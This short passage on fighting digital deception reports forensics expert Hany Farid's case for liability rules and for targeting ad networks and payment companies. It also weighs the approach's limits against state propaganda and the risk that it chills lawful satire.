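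Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, prefers to target the business of deception. In an interview with Scientific American, he argued for new liability rules and for action at the choke points that make digital deception cheap and profitable. Advertising networks and payment companies are plausible examples, since scammers who ignore labelling laws still need to get paid. This approach would do less against a government that spreads propaganda without expecting a profit. Liability can also limit free expression, because a platform that has to pay for its users' fakes may delete lawful satire to be safe.
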